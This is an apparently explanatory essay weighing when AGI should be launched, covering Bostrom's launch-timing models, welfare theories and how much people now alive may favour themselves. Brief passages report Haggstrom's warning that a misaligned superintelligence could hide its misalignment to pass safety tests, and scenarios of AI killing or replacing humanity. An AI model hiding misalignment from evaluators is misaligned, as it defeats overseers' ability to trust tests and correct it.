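| Life after AGI is twice as good | Wait 6.7 years | Launch now | Launch now |
| Each extra year adds less value | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 4.4 years | Launch now |

None of these assumptions changes the answer by more than a few years if safety progress is reasonably quick, but a single one can change it from "launch now" to "never" if progress is slow or absent.

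Discounting means counting a year of life for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, a year fifty years away counts less than a quarter as much as this one. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years at full value, and the 40 years about 18, so the threshold for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to 44%. Someone who cares about her seventies almost as much as about next year will find 3% high. But many people care little about the year 3000, so they discount the future too.

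If life after AGI would be better as well as longer, people have a reason to want it sooner. Discounting can then shorten the wait they would choose, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the better life. But even if life after AGI were 10,000 times better, a person would have to survive the launch to enjoy it, so quality can justify only so much risk. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with 40 years left should never want an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%, no matter how good life after AGI would be.

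The last row of the table accounts for ten more years mattering more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from research in health economics, but it may be too weak. He says few people would accept even odds on a bet that doubles their remaining life if they win and kills them at once if they lose. At the strength he uses, however, they should take the bet once the chance of winning is above 60%. Most people would probably still refuse, and anyone that cautious should wait longer for AGI than the table suggests.

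Others think that about seventy years make a full life and that further years add little. If so, AGI has much less to offer, and the young have the most to lose from an early launch because they haven't yet had their seventy years. Bostrom rejects this view and suspects that people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AGI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but not about whether anyone would want to live for 900 years.

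### Hurrying to AGI, then pausing

The formula also assumes that safety progress is steady and that AGI can be launched on any date, although nobody can launch it yet. Bostrom therefore considers the time until AGI becomes possible separately from any deliberate pause after that. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. He pictures weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the old pace, and then very slow progress indefinitely.

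On these assumptions, Bostrom's conclusion is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It can be worth hurrying to the point where AGI is possible, to reach the productive period sooner, and the best pause after that usually lasts months or a few years.

This holds only if the burst of safety progress is real and somebody is able to stop. Bostrom says that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause alone for long. He adds that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret programmes or become a permanent ban. The case for wishing for a fast approach is therefore weaker if a pause is unlikely, because people would face the extra danger of hurrying without the safety progress expected from the pause.

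In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely at the start. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 99% risk nearly always fails, but a pass does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems with those risks pass 90% and 80% of the time. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing. Under this plan, the launch typically comes within a year or two, or later if the system was very dangerous to begin with.

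Someone who wants AGI only if the risk is below 1% could not rely on tests this crude to find out whether it is. Real tests could be even less reliable. Bostrom's tests give a dangerous system no way to cheat, but Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment.

### A forecast from 2023

An earlier model dealt with the same dangers from the point of view of one person. In 2023 a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum posted "Immortality or death by AGI", also titled *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. The writer, an American born in 2001, ran simulations of how their own life might end:

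| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
| Dies before AGI arrives | 10% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before the solution to ageing | 1% |

The simulations used the forecasting site Metaculus's median arrival date for AGI, which was then 2034, and the writer's fairly pessimistic estimates of the risk. They used an 80% chance that survivors of AGI would eventually solve ageing, after five years on average. Death rates came from American life tables, so the simulated people aged as real people do, unlike those in Bostrom's formula.

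The writer also tried more conventional assumptions, with a median arrival date of 2056 and a risk that starts at 15% and falls to 1% by 2060. The chance of dying from AGI then dropped to between 1% and 4% for most birth years. So the 35% mostly reflects what one person believed about AGI in 2023 and isn't a current forecast.

The writer denied that the results were a reason to speed up AGI, even for most purely selfish people. An earlier launch would save some people from dying before AGI, but it would also kill some who would have survived a later one. The writer had a 10% chance of dying before AGI and a 35% chance of dying from it, so making AGI safer could help far more than making it come sooner. Living healthily would help too. People born much earlier are more likely to die before AGI arrives.

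### Would the extra years come, and who would get them?

In Bostrom's models, the death rate drops on the day of the launch. Even the 2023 model's average delay of five years looks short. One commenter called it almost certainly wrong, since attempts to slow ageing have made little progress and researchers have to wait for people to age to see the results of experiments. Bostrom similarly doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but he doesn't estimate how long they would take.

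If the cures took 20 years on average, a woman with nine years left would have less than a one-in-three chance of living to receive them. Oddly, this hardly changes what she should want according to the model, because even a small chance of 1,400 years is worth much more than nine years. If the prize were more ordinary, her answer would change. With a gain of 20 years, she should want to wait about three years for a safer launch, and someone with 40 years left should wait 19.5 years instead of 9.4. The selfish case for haste is therefore mostly a case for people who expect AGI to abolish ageing. (Some critics of haste do expect it. Haggstrom, who is 58, thinks the prospects for radical life extension look "excellent" if superintelligence is aligned.)

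Bostrom also supposes that everyone gets the treatment, leaving aside whether the country that leads in AI would benefit more than others. If only one person in ten gets the 1,400 years, everyone else keeps their 40, and you don't know which group you will be in, the threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 77%. If only one person in a hundred gets the 1,400 years, it falls to 25%.

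This could reverse Bostrom's advice to the poor. He argues that they should want AGI sooner than the rich, since they have less to lose and on average fewer years left. But the institute's forecasters doubted that new drugs would do much for the sick in poor countries, and a man who will never see the treatment would be risking his life for someone else's cure. (Whether the worse off should get extra weight in the decision is a separate question.)

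### Longer lives without AGI

The surgery comparison leaves out the possibility that the patient could recover with better medicine. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing, with or without the help of weaker AI, could delay the best launch date considerably. In his example, people are confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer AGI launch, because most people now alive could expect to live that long. This applies even before the treatment exists, as long as people have good reason to expect it.

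By his formula, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 15 if ordinary medicine raised the average person's remaining years from 40 to 80, and to about 32 if it raised them to 400. If medicine alone brought everyone's death rate down to 1 in 1,400, AGI would have no years to add, and the only selfish reason to risk it would be a better life.

Several readers complained that Bostrom works out what such a breakthrough would change but never estimates how likely it is. This is a gap, given how carefully he treats the pace of safety research. He answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He was more hopeful about the science of cryonics, the preservation of bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. He thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough,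 but almost nobody signs up.

If longevity research takes thirty years to produce anything, it is a poor substitute for AGI for an 80-year-old. It is much more attractive to a 30-year-old, who has about fifty years for it to succeed and avoids the risk that AGI kills everyone. He can consistently wish that AGI never comes and hope to live to 150.

### Outcomes worse than death

In all of Bostrom's models, the worst personal outcome of launching AGI is death. Some readers thought this too optimistic because they feared that whoever controls a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude or torment them for pleasure. Another reader replied that masters would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better, but admitted that this doesn't rule out cruelty.

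Medicine that could keep someone healthy for 1,400 years could presumably also keep them alive and miserable for as long. If the miserable life were as bad as the healthy one is good, a 10% chance of it would be as bad as a 20% chance of death. If it were ten times as bad, a 9% chance of it would make launching AGI now worse than never launching it, even with no chance of extinction. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, but anyone who counts 1,400 years of healthy life in favour of AGI should also weigh the risk of an equally long miserable one.

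Bostrom defines the probability of catastrophe as the chance that everyone dies. Because a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, he infers that the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could be above 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%. That inference holds only if the survivors' lives would be worth living, and people at the mercy of a misaligned superintelligence would have the most reason to doubt that.

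## Which preferences about AGI carry moral weight

Calculations about when to launch AGI concern what would be good for people, which may differ from what they want. Two women of 80 might each have a failing heart and about nine years left. One longs for AGI, while the other would rather die in the world she knows than live for centuries in one she doesn't. Bostrom's simple formula gives the same launch date for both, because it has no term for what either woman wants. If a government cared equally about both women, should it count the first woman's longing as a reason to launch sooner, or only her failing heart?

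### Does wanting add anything?

On preference-satisfaction theories of welfare, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. The economist Harsanyi defends such a theory in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He points out that people want real success and real love, not an illusion of them, even if they could never tell the difference. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, not to feel good about having helped. So he thinks happiness can't be the only measure of how well a life goes. On his view, a cure benefits a woman who would want it if she knew the facts, but not one who would still refuse it.

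On other theories, wanting something carries no weight in itself. A hedonist would count the pleasure in the extra years, and someone who thinks that health, friendship and knowledge are good for everybody would count those. Both would probably say that the two women have much the same interest in a cure, and that the first woman's longing is at most evidence of that interest. Preferences can be good or bad evidence of a person's interests. The second woman may know better than any doctor how tired she is, while the first may want AGI mostly because her grandson talks about it so often.

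This disagreement hardly matters for ordinary heart surgery, because each woman could decide for herself. But someone has to weigh their wishes about AGI against each other and against those of 8 billion other people, so it matters which wishes count.

### Preferences about other people's lives

Even philosophers who think preferences carry moral weight usually exclude some. Five people's wishes can illustrate what difference this makes. A man with motor neurone disease wants AGI because it might cure him. An enthusiast has read about AGI since he was twelve and wants to see it. A mother wants her daughter to grow up in a world much like her own. A translator wants to keep translating. A campaigner wants nobody ever to have AGI.

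The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would count only personal preferences, which are about one's own life and share of goods, and not external preferences, which are about how other people live or what they receive. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) describes his example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may support the exclusion because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that counting the external preference would be a form of double counting, because a black applicant's chances would then depend on how much other people liked or respected him, as well as on how many wanted the same place.

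The mother's wish is external because it is about what her daughter gets. The daughter's own interest in a good childhood still counts, so leaving out her mother's wish is less harsh than it may seem. If that wish counted as well, the interests of a child with a dozen doting relatives would carry more weight than an orphan's. Bostrom considers love of family as part of a person's interests, but thinks it may roughly cancel out, since the young may want AGI sooner for their grandparents' sake and the old may want it later for their grandchildren's.

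The campaigner's wish is also external, though his fear for his own life is personal. The dying man's wish is personal, as is the enthusiast's if he wants the experience for himself. The translator's wish also seems personal at first.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences is undercounting, since the campaigner could complain that what he cares about most counts for nothing. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting begs the question, and Dworkin later said that he had meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument. His fuller argument is that a government that counts preferences because it regards everyone as equal cannot easily count a Nazi's preference that Jews have fewer of their wishes fulfilled.

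This argument works less well against the campaigner, who doesn't want anyone to have less than anyone else. A better reason to leave his wish out of the sum is that it is an opinion about what is right. A government that treated it as a desire would have to give it more weight whenever more people shared it, but AGI does not become more dangerous when more people think it is. If the campaigner has a good argument, it ought to influence the government even if he is the only person who makes it. The same goes for someone who thinks humanity has a duty to build minds greater than its own.

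### Envy and malice

Harsanyi at first proposed a narrower exclusion. According to Chang, he counted people's special concern for their family and friends, but left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. His reason was that we owe other people help out of general goodwill, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another. (He later agreed with Dworkin about leaving out all external preferences.)

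Under the narrower rule, the mother's wish counts. The campaigner's counts if he wants to protect people, but not if he just can't bear the thought of billionaires living for ever. Even a dying man's wish could count only in part, if he wanted AGI at any risk because he resented healthy people and wanted them to share his danger. He would still have a claim to a cure, but no claim to have others put in danger.

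Motives are often mixed, and people hide the worst of them, so a government could rarely apply this rule. It is more useful to someone examining their own wish.

### Wishes that never touch one's own life

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, after he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. Parfit gets what he wanted, but he finds it implausible that this makes his life go better.

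Suppose the enthusiast is in a hospice, and AGI starts running in a distant laboratory the day before he dies, but nobody tells him. AGI has arrived in his lifetime, as he wished, yet it is hard to see what good it did him. He needed to know about it, and being alive when it arrived mattered only because he could not have known otherwise.

The same reasoning applies to a campaigner against AGI who dies in 2040. If somebody builds AGI in 2060, his wish fails, but his life has gone no worse. The mother's wish can count, because Harsanyi takes Parfit's restriction to allow wishes for the well-being of family and close friends but exclude wishes about the distant future. Harsanyi doubts that the restriction is necessary, because he expects sensible people to give wishes about the distant future little priority anyway. AGI is an awkward case for him because some sensible people care more about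 whether humanity survives the next thousand years than about their own next ten.

### Strength of desire and strength of claim

Someone can want a thing very badly and still have a weak claim to it. Scanlon (1975) argues in *Preference and urgency* that judging the urgency of people's claims only by their preferences conflicts strongly with our intuitions. His best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man has a stronger claim to our help with getting enough to eat than with building the monument, even if he cares more about the monument.

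The enthusiast is like the monument builder. He might give up ten years of his life to see AGI and still have a weaker claim than the dying man, who may be too ill to want anything much. This matters because there could be many enthusiasts. If a billion of them would each give up one day of life to see AGI a year sooner, their wishes add up to 2.7 million years, or the remaining lives of 68,000 people who can each expect another 40 years. A government that considered only the strength of preferences could then accept tens of thousands of deaths for a spectacle. Giving each enthusiast's wish less weight would help, but the problem returns if there are enough enthusiasts, unless we also deny that many small benefits can together outweigh a life.

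The translator has a strong claim to an income, because she has to pay her rent. She has a weaker claim to earn it by translating, but that claim still matters if the work is much of what makes her life worth living. Similarly, the mother has a stronger claim to her daughter's safety than to a world that looks familiar.

Scanlon concedes that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. Saying that food is more urgent than a monument because people care more about food appeals to preferences again, and saying that it is more urgent simply because it is more important explains nothing. So a translator who, after careful thought, would rather keep her craft than gain ten years of life can fairly ask why the ten years should count for more.

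Applying the four proposals to the five wishes gives quite different results:

| | Leave out external preferences | Leave out antisocial preferences | Leave out wishes that don't touch one's life | Go by urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying man wants a cure | Counts | Counts | Counts | Very strong claim |
| Enthusiast wants to see AGI | Counts | Counts | Counts if he knows about it | Weak claim |
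| Mother wants a familiar world for her daughter | Only the daughter's interest counts | Counts | Counts | Strong for safety, weaker for familiarity |
| Translator wants to keep her craft | Counts, at least in part | Counts | Counts | Strong for income, weaker for the craft |
| Campaigner wants nobody to have AGI | Does not count | Counts unless he is envious or spiteful | Counts only if AGI would affect him | Depends on the harm he wants to prevent |

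Only the dying man does well in every column. The enthusiast does nearly as well except on urgency, which suggests that a wish can be innocent and entirely one's own and still matter very little. The campaigner could be asking for something extremely urgent, everybody's survival, in a form that Dworkin would not count. But the people he wants to save have their own interest in surviving, which counts whether or not he campaigns.

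### Can a wish about a shared world be about oneself?

It is hard to say whether the translator's wish is external. AGI would not stop her from translating novels, but it might stop publishers from paying her and readers from needing her, so part of what she wants is for other people to behave in a certain way. The same is true of a man with asthma who wants clean air, yet few people would call his interest in his own lungs external.

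One way to separate wishes about one's own life from wishes about the wider world is to imagine a valley that AGI could never affect. If living there would stop a person minding what happened elsewhere, her wish was about her own life. The dying man would take a cure from any source, whether or not he lived in the valley. The enthusiast would be satisfied with a private demonstration of AGI. The translator might move to the valley if enough readers came too, and the mother might move there with her daughter. The campaigner would refuse to move because AGI would still exist outside.

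Dworkin faced a similar difficulty with the public display of pornography. According to Chang, he let people's dislike of seeing it justify some limits, apparently because he thought nobody could separate their personal taste from their moral disapproval. Chang thinks that a preference based on a moral view can count as long as it concerns one's own experience and not how others should live. By that reasoning, a patient's wish for a human doctor should count even if she wants one because she disapproves of AI, since the wish concerns her own care. Chang also notes that Dworkin never said what a "good" is. If other people living as I like is a good for me, every external preference becomes a personal one.

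Many reasons for wishing against AGI, apart from fear of death, are mixed in this way. The essay *Mourning a life without AI* describes the plan most people have for their lives, which is to go to school, get a job, have children, retire and die. It argues that if superintelligence arrives within ten years, that plan no longer works, and long degrees and pensions make much less sense. A student halfway through medical training, for example, has a personal stake in the old plan.

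Another essay, *Varieties of Doom*, lists "existential ennui" among the harms of AI. This is the feeling that the social world has ended, because AI systems can fill the social and emotional roles that people now play for each other. If a man's friends all come to prefer talking to machines, his loneliness is a personal harm and should surely count against AGI. The obvious remedy is for his friends to choose differently, but he has no right to their time.

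No such valley exists, so fulfilling a wish about AGI always affects other people, even if the person wishing cares only about themselves. The dying man's wish and the translator's may both count, but being self-regarding is no reason to favour either.

### What most people would refuse

Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's models leave out most of what people care about. To support this, he imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts that they would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and thinks they would find the question absurd.

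Haggstrom is guessing, and some people would be baffled because they don't believe anyone could live to 1,000, not because they would refuse the risk. But most people probably would refuse a large risk, and his point doesn't depend on the exact figure. He says he cares about future generations, and a calculation about the welfare of people now alive cannot capture that.

Bostrom's first answer is that he analysed only part of the question. In a preface to the version he posted online, he says that judging which timeline is best all things considered requires taking other important factors into account. He also says he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view, like a caucus in a parliament of moral theories.

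Philosophers often restrict a question in this way, and the restriction is a fair defence of the calculations. It is a weaker defence of the comparison with surgery, which the paper presents without qualification as the better analogy. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's stated restriction "a kind of deniability clause" and holds him responsible for choosing which part of the question to publish first.

One reader mentioned that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help by explaining things better and perhaps by improving people's minds. He added that most devices, and to some extent institutions, are already black boxes to most people. This is a good answer to someone who wants to know how things work. But the mother wants a world she knows how to prepare her daughter for, and a clear explanation of a strange world would not give her that.

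Bostrom's other answer is that what people say they want may differ from what would serve them. In a footnote, he suggests that they may have different beliefs about how risky AGI is or how good life would be afterwards, misunderstand their own interests, or say what sounds respectable. The same footnote also mentions love for a grandchild, concern for future generations, and the hope of glory or profit from AGI. These motives aren't mistakes, so many people would still want things that his models leave out even if everyone knew all the facts.

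### Respect or paternalism?

Correcting someone's mistake can be a way of respecting them. Harsanyi imagines Ron, a man with pneumonia who asks for one medicine because he wrongly thinks it works better than another. Harsanyi calls the preference Ron expresses his actual preference. Ron's informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for the medicine that works.

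Some wishes about AGI resemble Ron's. A woman may want AGI next year because she thinks cures would follow within a month, and a man may oppose it because he thinks all the experts expect it to kill everyone. Both are wrong about the facts and might change their minds if somebody corrected them.

But Harsanyi would not let anyone replace a person's aims. He gives the example of Peter, who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer may say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects, but not that he chose wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable. Harsanyi also mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers during his last, very painful illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. A translator who has read all the forecasts and still prefers 40 years with her craft to 1,400 without it may be making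 the same kind of choice.

People can also change their aims by living differently. Harsanyi discusses someone who dislikes caviar but would love it after training his palate. He says this person has an informed preference for eating caviar with a trained palate, but none for eating it with an untrained one. Similarly, the daughter might grow up to love a world her mother would never get used to. That gives the mother reason to worry less about her daughter, but it doesn't show that the mother secretly wants to live there.

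A more serious problem is deciding whose facts to use. Harsanyi admits that an observer can correct another person's preferences only by using the observer's own best information, so observers with different beliefs will reach different results. This rarely matters for pneumonia, because doctors mostly agree about the medicine, but it matters a great deal for AGI. Suppose a woman wants AGI only if her risk of dying from it is below 20%. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% will conclude that her informed preference is for AGI, while one who puts it at 70% will conclude that it is against AGI, and both could sincerely claim to be respecting her.

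Haggstrom expects some advocates of a fast launch to say that people are confused and that their true preferences match Bostrom's models. He calls this a kind of paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects it when it means offering people longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

Harsanyi also separates correcting a preference from forcing the correction on someone. He thinks we may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but may not forcibly stop him from drinking unless his behaviour would do him intolerable damage or seriously harm innocent bystanders.

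An advocate of AGI might say that death from old age is an intolerable harm, so people who refuse AGI need saving from themselves. But launching AGI would also endanger bystanders. A ban would override some people's informed wishes too, perhaps including those of a dying man who wants AGI. But its supporters needn't claim to know his mind better than he does, because they can say they are protecting everyone else.

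Bostrom told a critic that in the surgery comparison the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can help her make it. This is a good model for responding to the woman of 80 who doesn't want AGI. Her doctor could tell her what the treatments might do and how widely experts disagree about the danger, then ask her again. If she still says no, it would be paternalistic to conclude that she can't have understood.

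## One's own lifetime against other people's lives

An 80-year-old woman who longs for AGI may be right about her own interests. If she has a failing heart and nine years left, a launch this year might be best for her, even if a safer, later launch would be better for most other people. Few people think she must care about a stranger as much as she cares about herself, so the question is how far she may favour a launch date because she will be alive to see it.

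### A permission to favour oneself

Consequentialists hold that people must always do whatever has the best results overall, counting everyone's interests equally. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, thinks this is too demanding. He would let each person count her own interests up to M times as heavily as anyone else's. She may then do as she prefers, unless an alternative would spare other people a loss more than M times as great as the one it would impose on her. If M is 10, she may keep a benefit even if others lose up to ten times as much as a result, but she is also free to give it up.

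Scheffler rejects a cruder rule that people must do what is best half the time and may do anything they like the other half. So a lifetime of generosity would not entitle the woman to one wholly selfish decision about AGI.

Suppose she could choose the date, and that a launch this year would be 2 percentage points more likely to kill everyone than a launch next year. Among 8.2 billion people, 2 points amount to 164 million expected deaths. If AGI could save everyone who would otherwise die during the wait, launching this year would prevent about 62 million deaths. On balance, the earlier launch would therefore add about 102 million expected deaths among other people. Even if she were certain to die during the wait, M would have to be above 100 million to permit the earlier launch.

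No plausible M is close to that. Most people think nobody is morally required to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If losing one's own life is about as bad as losing $10 million, that belief implies an M of at least 1,000. An M of 1,000 would generously let her put her own life ahead of a thousand strangers' lives, but a thousand people are only about 0.00001% of humanity, so the permission would hardly change the launch date.

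Having almost no control over the date doesn't change the ratio between her gain and other people's loss. If her vote or donation has perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the date, her chance of gaining from it is as small as her chance of harming them.

The permission also doesn't justify a man of 30 in wanting to delay AGI to save his career. If a year's delay lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 8 million people from AGI but lead to 62 million deaths, a net loss that his career can't outweigh.

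Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices, perhaps including dying, are so great that morality can never require them. Such a limit would allow a woman to refuse to give up her life to save others, but it should not allow her to endanger everyone to save herself. Kagan shows in *Recent Work on the Limits of Obligation* that Scheffler has trouble drawing this distinction, because his permission depends on how much other people lose and ignores who causes the loss. So if I may keep $10,000 that would have saved a stranger, I may apparently also kill my rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

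In an essay for a later edition of the book, Scheffler replies that the two cases differ in how much I have to give up. Murder brings horror, shame and the risk of prison, so I lose little by giving up the inheritance. It is also usually much easier to avoid harming people than to rescue them. For example, anyone can refrain from sending poisoned food to starving people, but feeding them is expensive.

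These replies don't help much with AGI. Someone who hurries a launch may break no law, feel no horror and become rich, and for the dying woman, refraining could mean losing her only chance of a cure. Scheffler also considers adding a ban on harming others for the sake of ends that are not best overall, and AGI seems to need it. With that ban, she may spend her savings on her own heart and give nothing to safety research, but she may not harm others to get her cure. (Whether exposing people to a risk already wrongs them is a question about their rights.)

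Another repair is to drop the fixed multiplier. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) objects to Scheffler's version and sketches a permission in which costs, values and reasons are not proportional to each other. It might let someone save herself rather than five strangers, yet give her own life almost no extra weight when millions of lives are at stake.

### What a year's delay costs

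The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of 8.2 billion people. If AGI would have saved all of these people, and only existing lives count, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.76 percentage points.

By this standard, a ten-year pause that cut the risk from 2% to 1% would do far more harm than good. It would save an expected 82 million people from AGI but lead to about 620 million deaths. Even a two-year pause would lead to more deaths than it prevented if it reduced the risk by the same amount. But if one year of work cut the risk from 20% to 18%, waiting would save an expected 164 million people and lead to at most 62 million deaths.

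The break-even point changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AGI saves everyone who would have died that year, and the launch is very likely to succeed | 0.76 points |
| The launch has only a 50% chance of success | 0.38 points |
| AGI saves only half of those people | 0.38 points |
| AGI adds just ten years to each life, and we count years instead of lives | 0.15 points |
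| AGI also ends a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 0.86 points |

A riskier AGI launch reduces the harm of delay, because people who die waiting lose a cure only if the launch would have worked. Counting years of life instead of deaths makes a large difference when the cure would add only a few years. If it would add ten, for example, a person who dies waiting loses those ten years, while the average person killed in a catastrophe loses about 50, the 40 she had left plus the ten she would have gained.

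If cures always arrive 20 years after AGI is launched, delaying the launch by a year still delays the cures by a year, and roughly another year's worth of people die before they come. Delay would cause far fewer deaths only if the cures would have arrived at nearly the same time anyway, perhaps because clinics and factories are the bottleneck.

The most important assumption is that waiting makes AGI safer. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. Computer chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances dangerously fast once the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. An exemption for national security might shift the work to the military. If a year's delay raised the risk, it would be bad for present and future people alike. Nobody has measured how fast the risk falls, so nobody knows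 enough to call a delay obviously right or obviously wrong for people now alive.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

The sums are very different if possible future people count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, and supposed that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, each second's delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If people could live as simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, the number lost per second would have 30 digits.

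Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", even though this argument seems to favor the greatest possible hurry. He uses "existential risk" to mean the risk that intelligent life from Earth will end, or will permanently and drastically fall short of what it could have become. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses only about a billionth of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

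On these figures, a year's delay does as much good as harm if it lowers the risk by one in a billion, which is less than a seven-millionth of 0.76 percentage points. The woman of 80 and the 62 million people who would die that year have almost no effect on the result.

A utilitarian who counts future people must accept 62 million deaths to lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, which saves, on average, about eight people now alive. Most people would surely refuse, and some will see this as a reason to distrust the calculation. They could still care a great deal about future generations without adding up lives in this way. In practice, nobody could tell whether a policy lowered the risk by one in a billion or raised it. The realistic disagreement is about delays that lower the risk by, say, 0.1 percentage points a year. That is too little to justify the deaths during the delay if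 only people now alive count, but far more than enough if future people count equally.

Others doubt that safe AGI would secure so much, because values change in every generation. Our distant descendants may care about things we would find repellent, so aligned AGI might only postpone a future we would dislike. But a ten-year-old girl has good reason to avoid being hit by a car, even though she will be a very different person at forty. People would also have a chance to influence gradual changes in values, which they would lose if humanity went extinct.

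In the same paper, Bostrom says that speed matters again on a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to enjoy the settled galaxies, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, which he puts in the same range as disasters such as world poverty and disease. But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that some people now alive will get there below about 1%, and they could gain enormously. Anyone who counts only the interests of people now alive must therefore weigh the danger of dying of old age against the danger of extinction, as Bostrom tries to do with his 2026 models. He can recommend patience in one paper and some haste in the other without contradiction because he counts different people's lives in each.

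### If AI systems took our place

One critic within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, disputes the step from "reduce existential risk" to "delay AGI". He argues that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave the galaxies empty, but AI systems that killed everyone might fill them with artificial minds. If those minds could be happy, a utilitarian should count their happiness as much as ours, because species makes no moral difference in itself. The future could then keep most of its value even if humans died out.

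The critic agrees that extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time. But every generation dies and is replaced by another, and he doubts that replacement by AI would be much worse for the long-term future than replacement by our grandchildren. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a wish to preserve the human species, which is not a utilitarian aim. If we care about actual people instead, many of them stand to gain if AGI arrives soon. He accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay by showing that AI minds would feel nothing, suffer terribly or pursue worse goals, but he thinks few people have made that case properly.

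Bostrom's own arithmetic supports a strong reply. If the AI systems' future would be only 0.1% worse on average than ours, lowering the risk of replacement by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of about 10,000 years. So even a small chance that AI minds feel nothing could be enough for a utilitarian to favour delay, provided there is no equal chance that their future would be better than ours.

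The critic thinks replacement might turn out well, because AI minds could be happier or kinder than human ones. A utilitarian therefore can't simply assume that replacement would be bad. But we know that people can be happy, and we don't know whether AI systems can. The AI systems would also have just killed 8 billion people, which is a reason to doubt that they would look after the minds they created.

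Other defenders of delay accept that their case isn't purely utilitarian, which is a problem only for people who claimed it was. They value things like friendship, humour and family life, and think future humans are much more likely to share these values than AI systems are. This need not be favouritism towards human DNA, since someone with this view could welcome a machine that loved its friends and regret human descendants who no longer had any.

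The critic also doubts that most people care much about the species. He imagines two futures. In one, everybody now alive gets a hundred wonderful years and dies painlessly, and then aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two brutal years and dies in pain, but a new set of humans takes over. Most people would probably choose the first. But that choice is weak evidence of who they think should come next, because the two futures differ so much for people now alive. A better test would offer a hundred wonderful years in both futures.

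### Old and young, sick and healthy, poor and rich

The 0.76% is an average across people whose risks differ widely. The woman of 80 has roughly an 11% chance of dying in the next year, while a healthy woman in her early twenties has about a 0.07% chance. A year's delay that lowered the risk from AGI by one percentage point would be good for the younger woman and bad for the older one.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom thinks it favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor, whose interests favour an early date, are worse off than most. If we counted the deaths during a year's delay double because most of them would be among badly off people, the delay would have to reduce the risk by twice as much to be justified, or about 1.5 percentage points.

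Bostrom disputes the idea that people in poor countries have a reason to prefer a later date for AGI because their populations are younger. He points out that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The younger average age of the poor narrows the gap in remaining years but does not close it. This argument assumes that the cures would reach them, which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts doubted.

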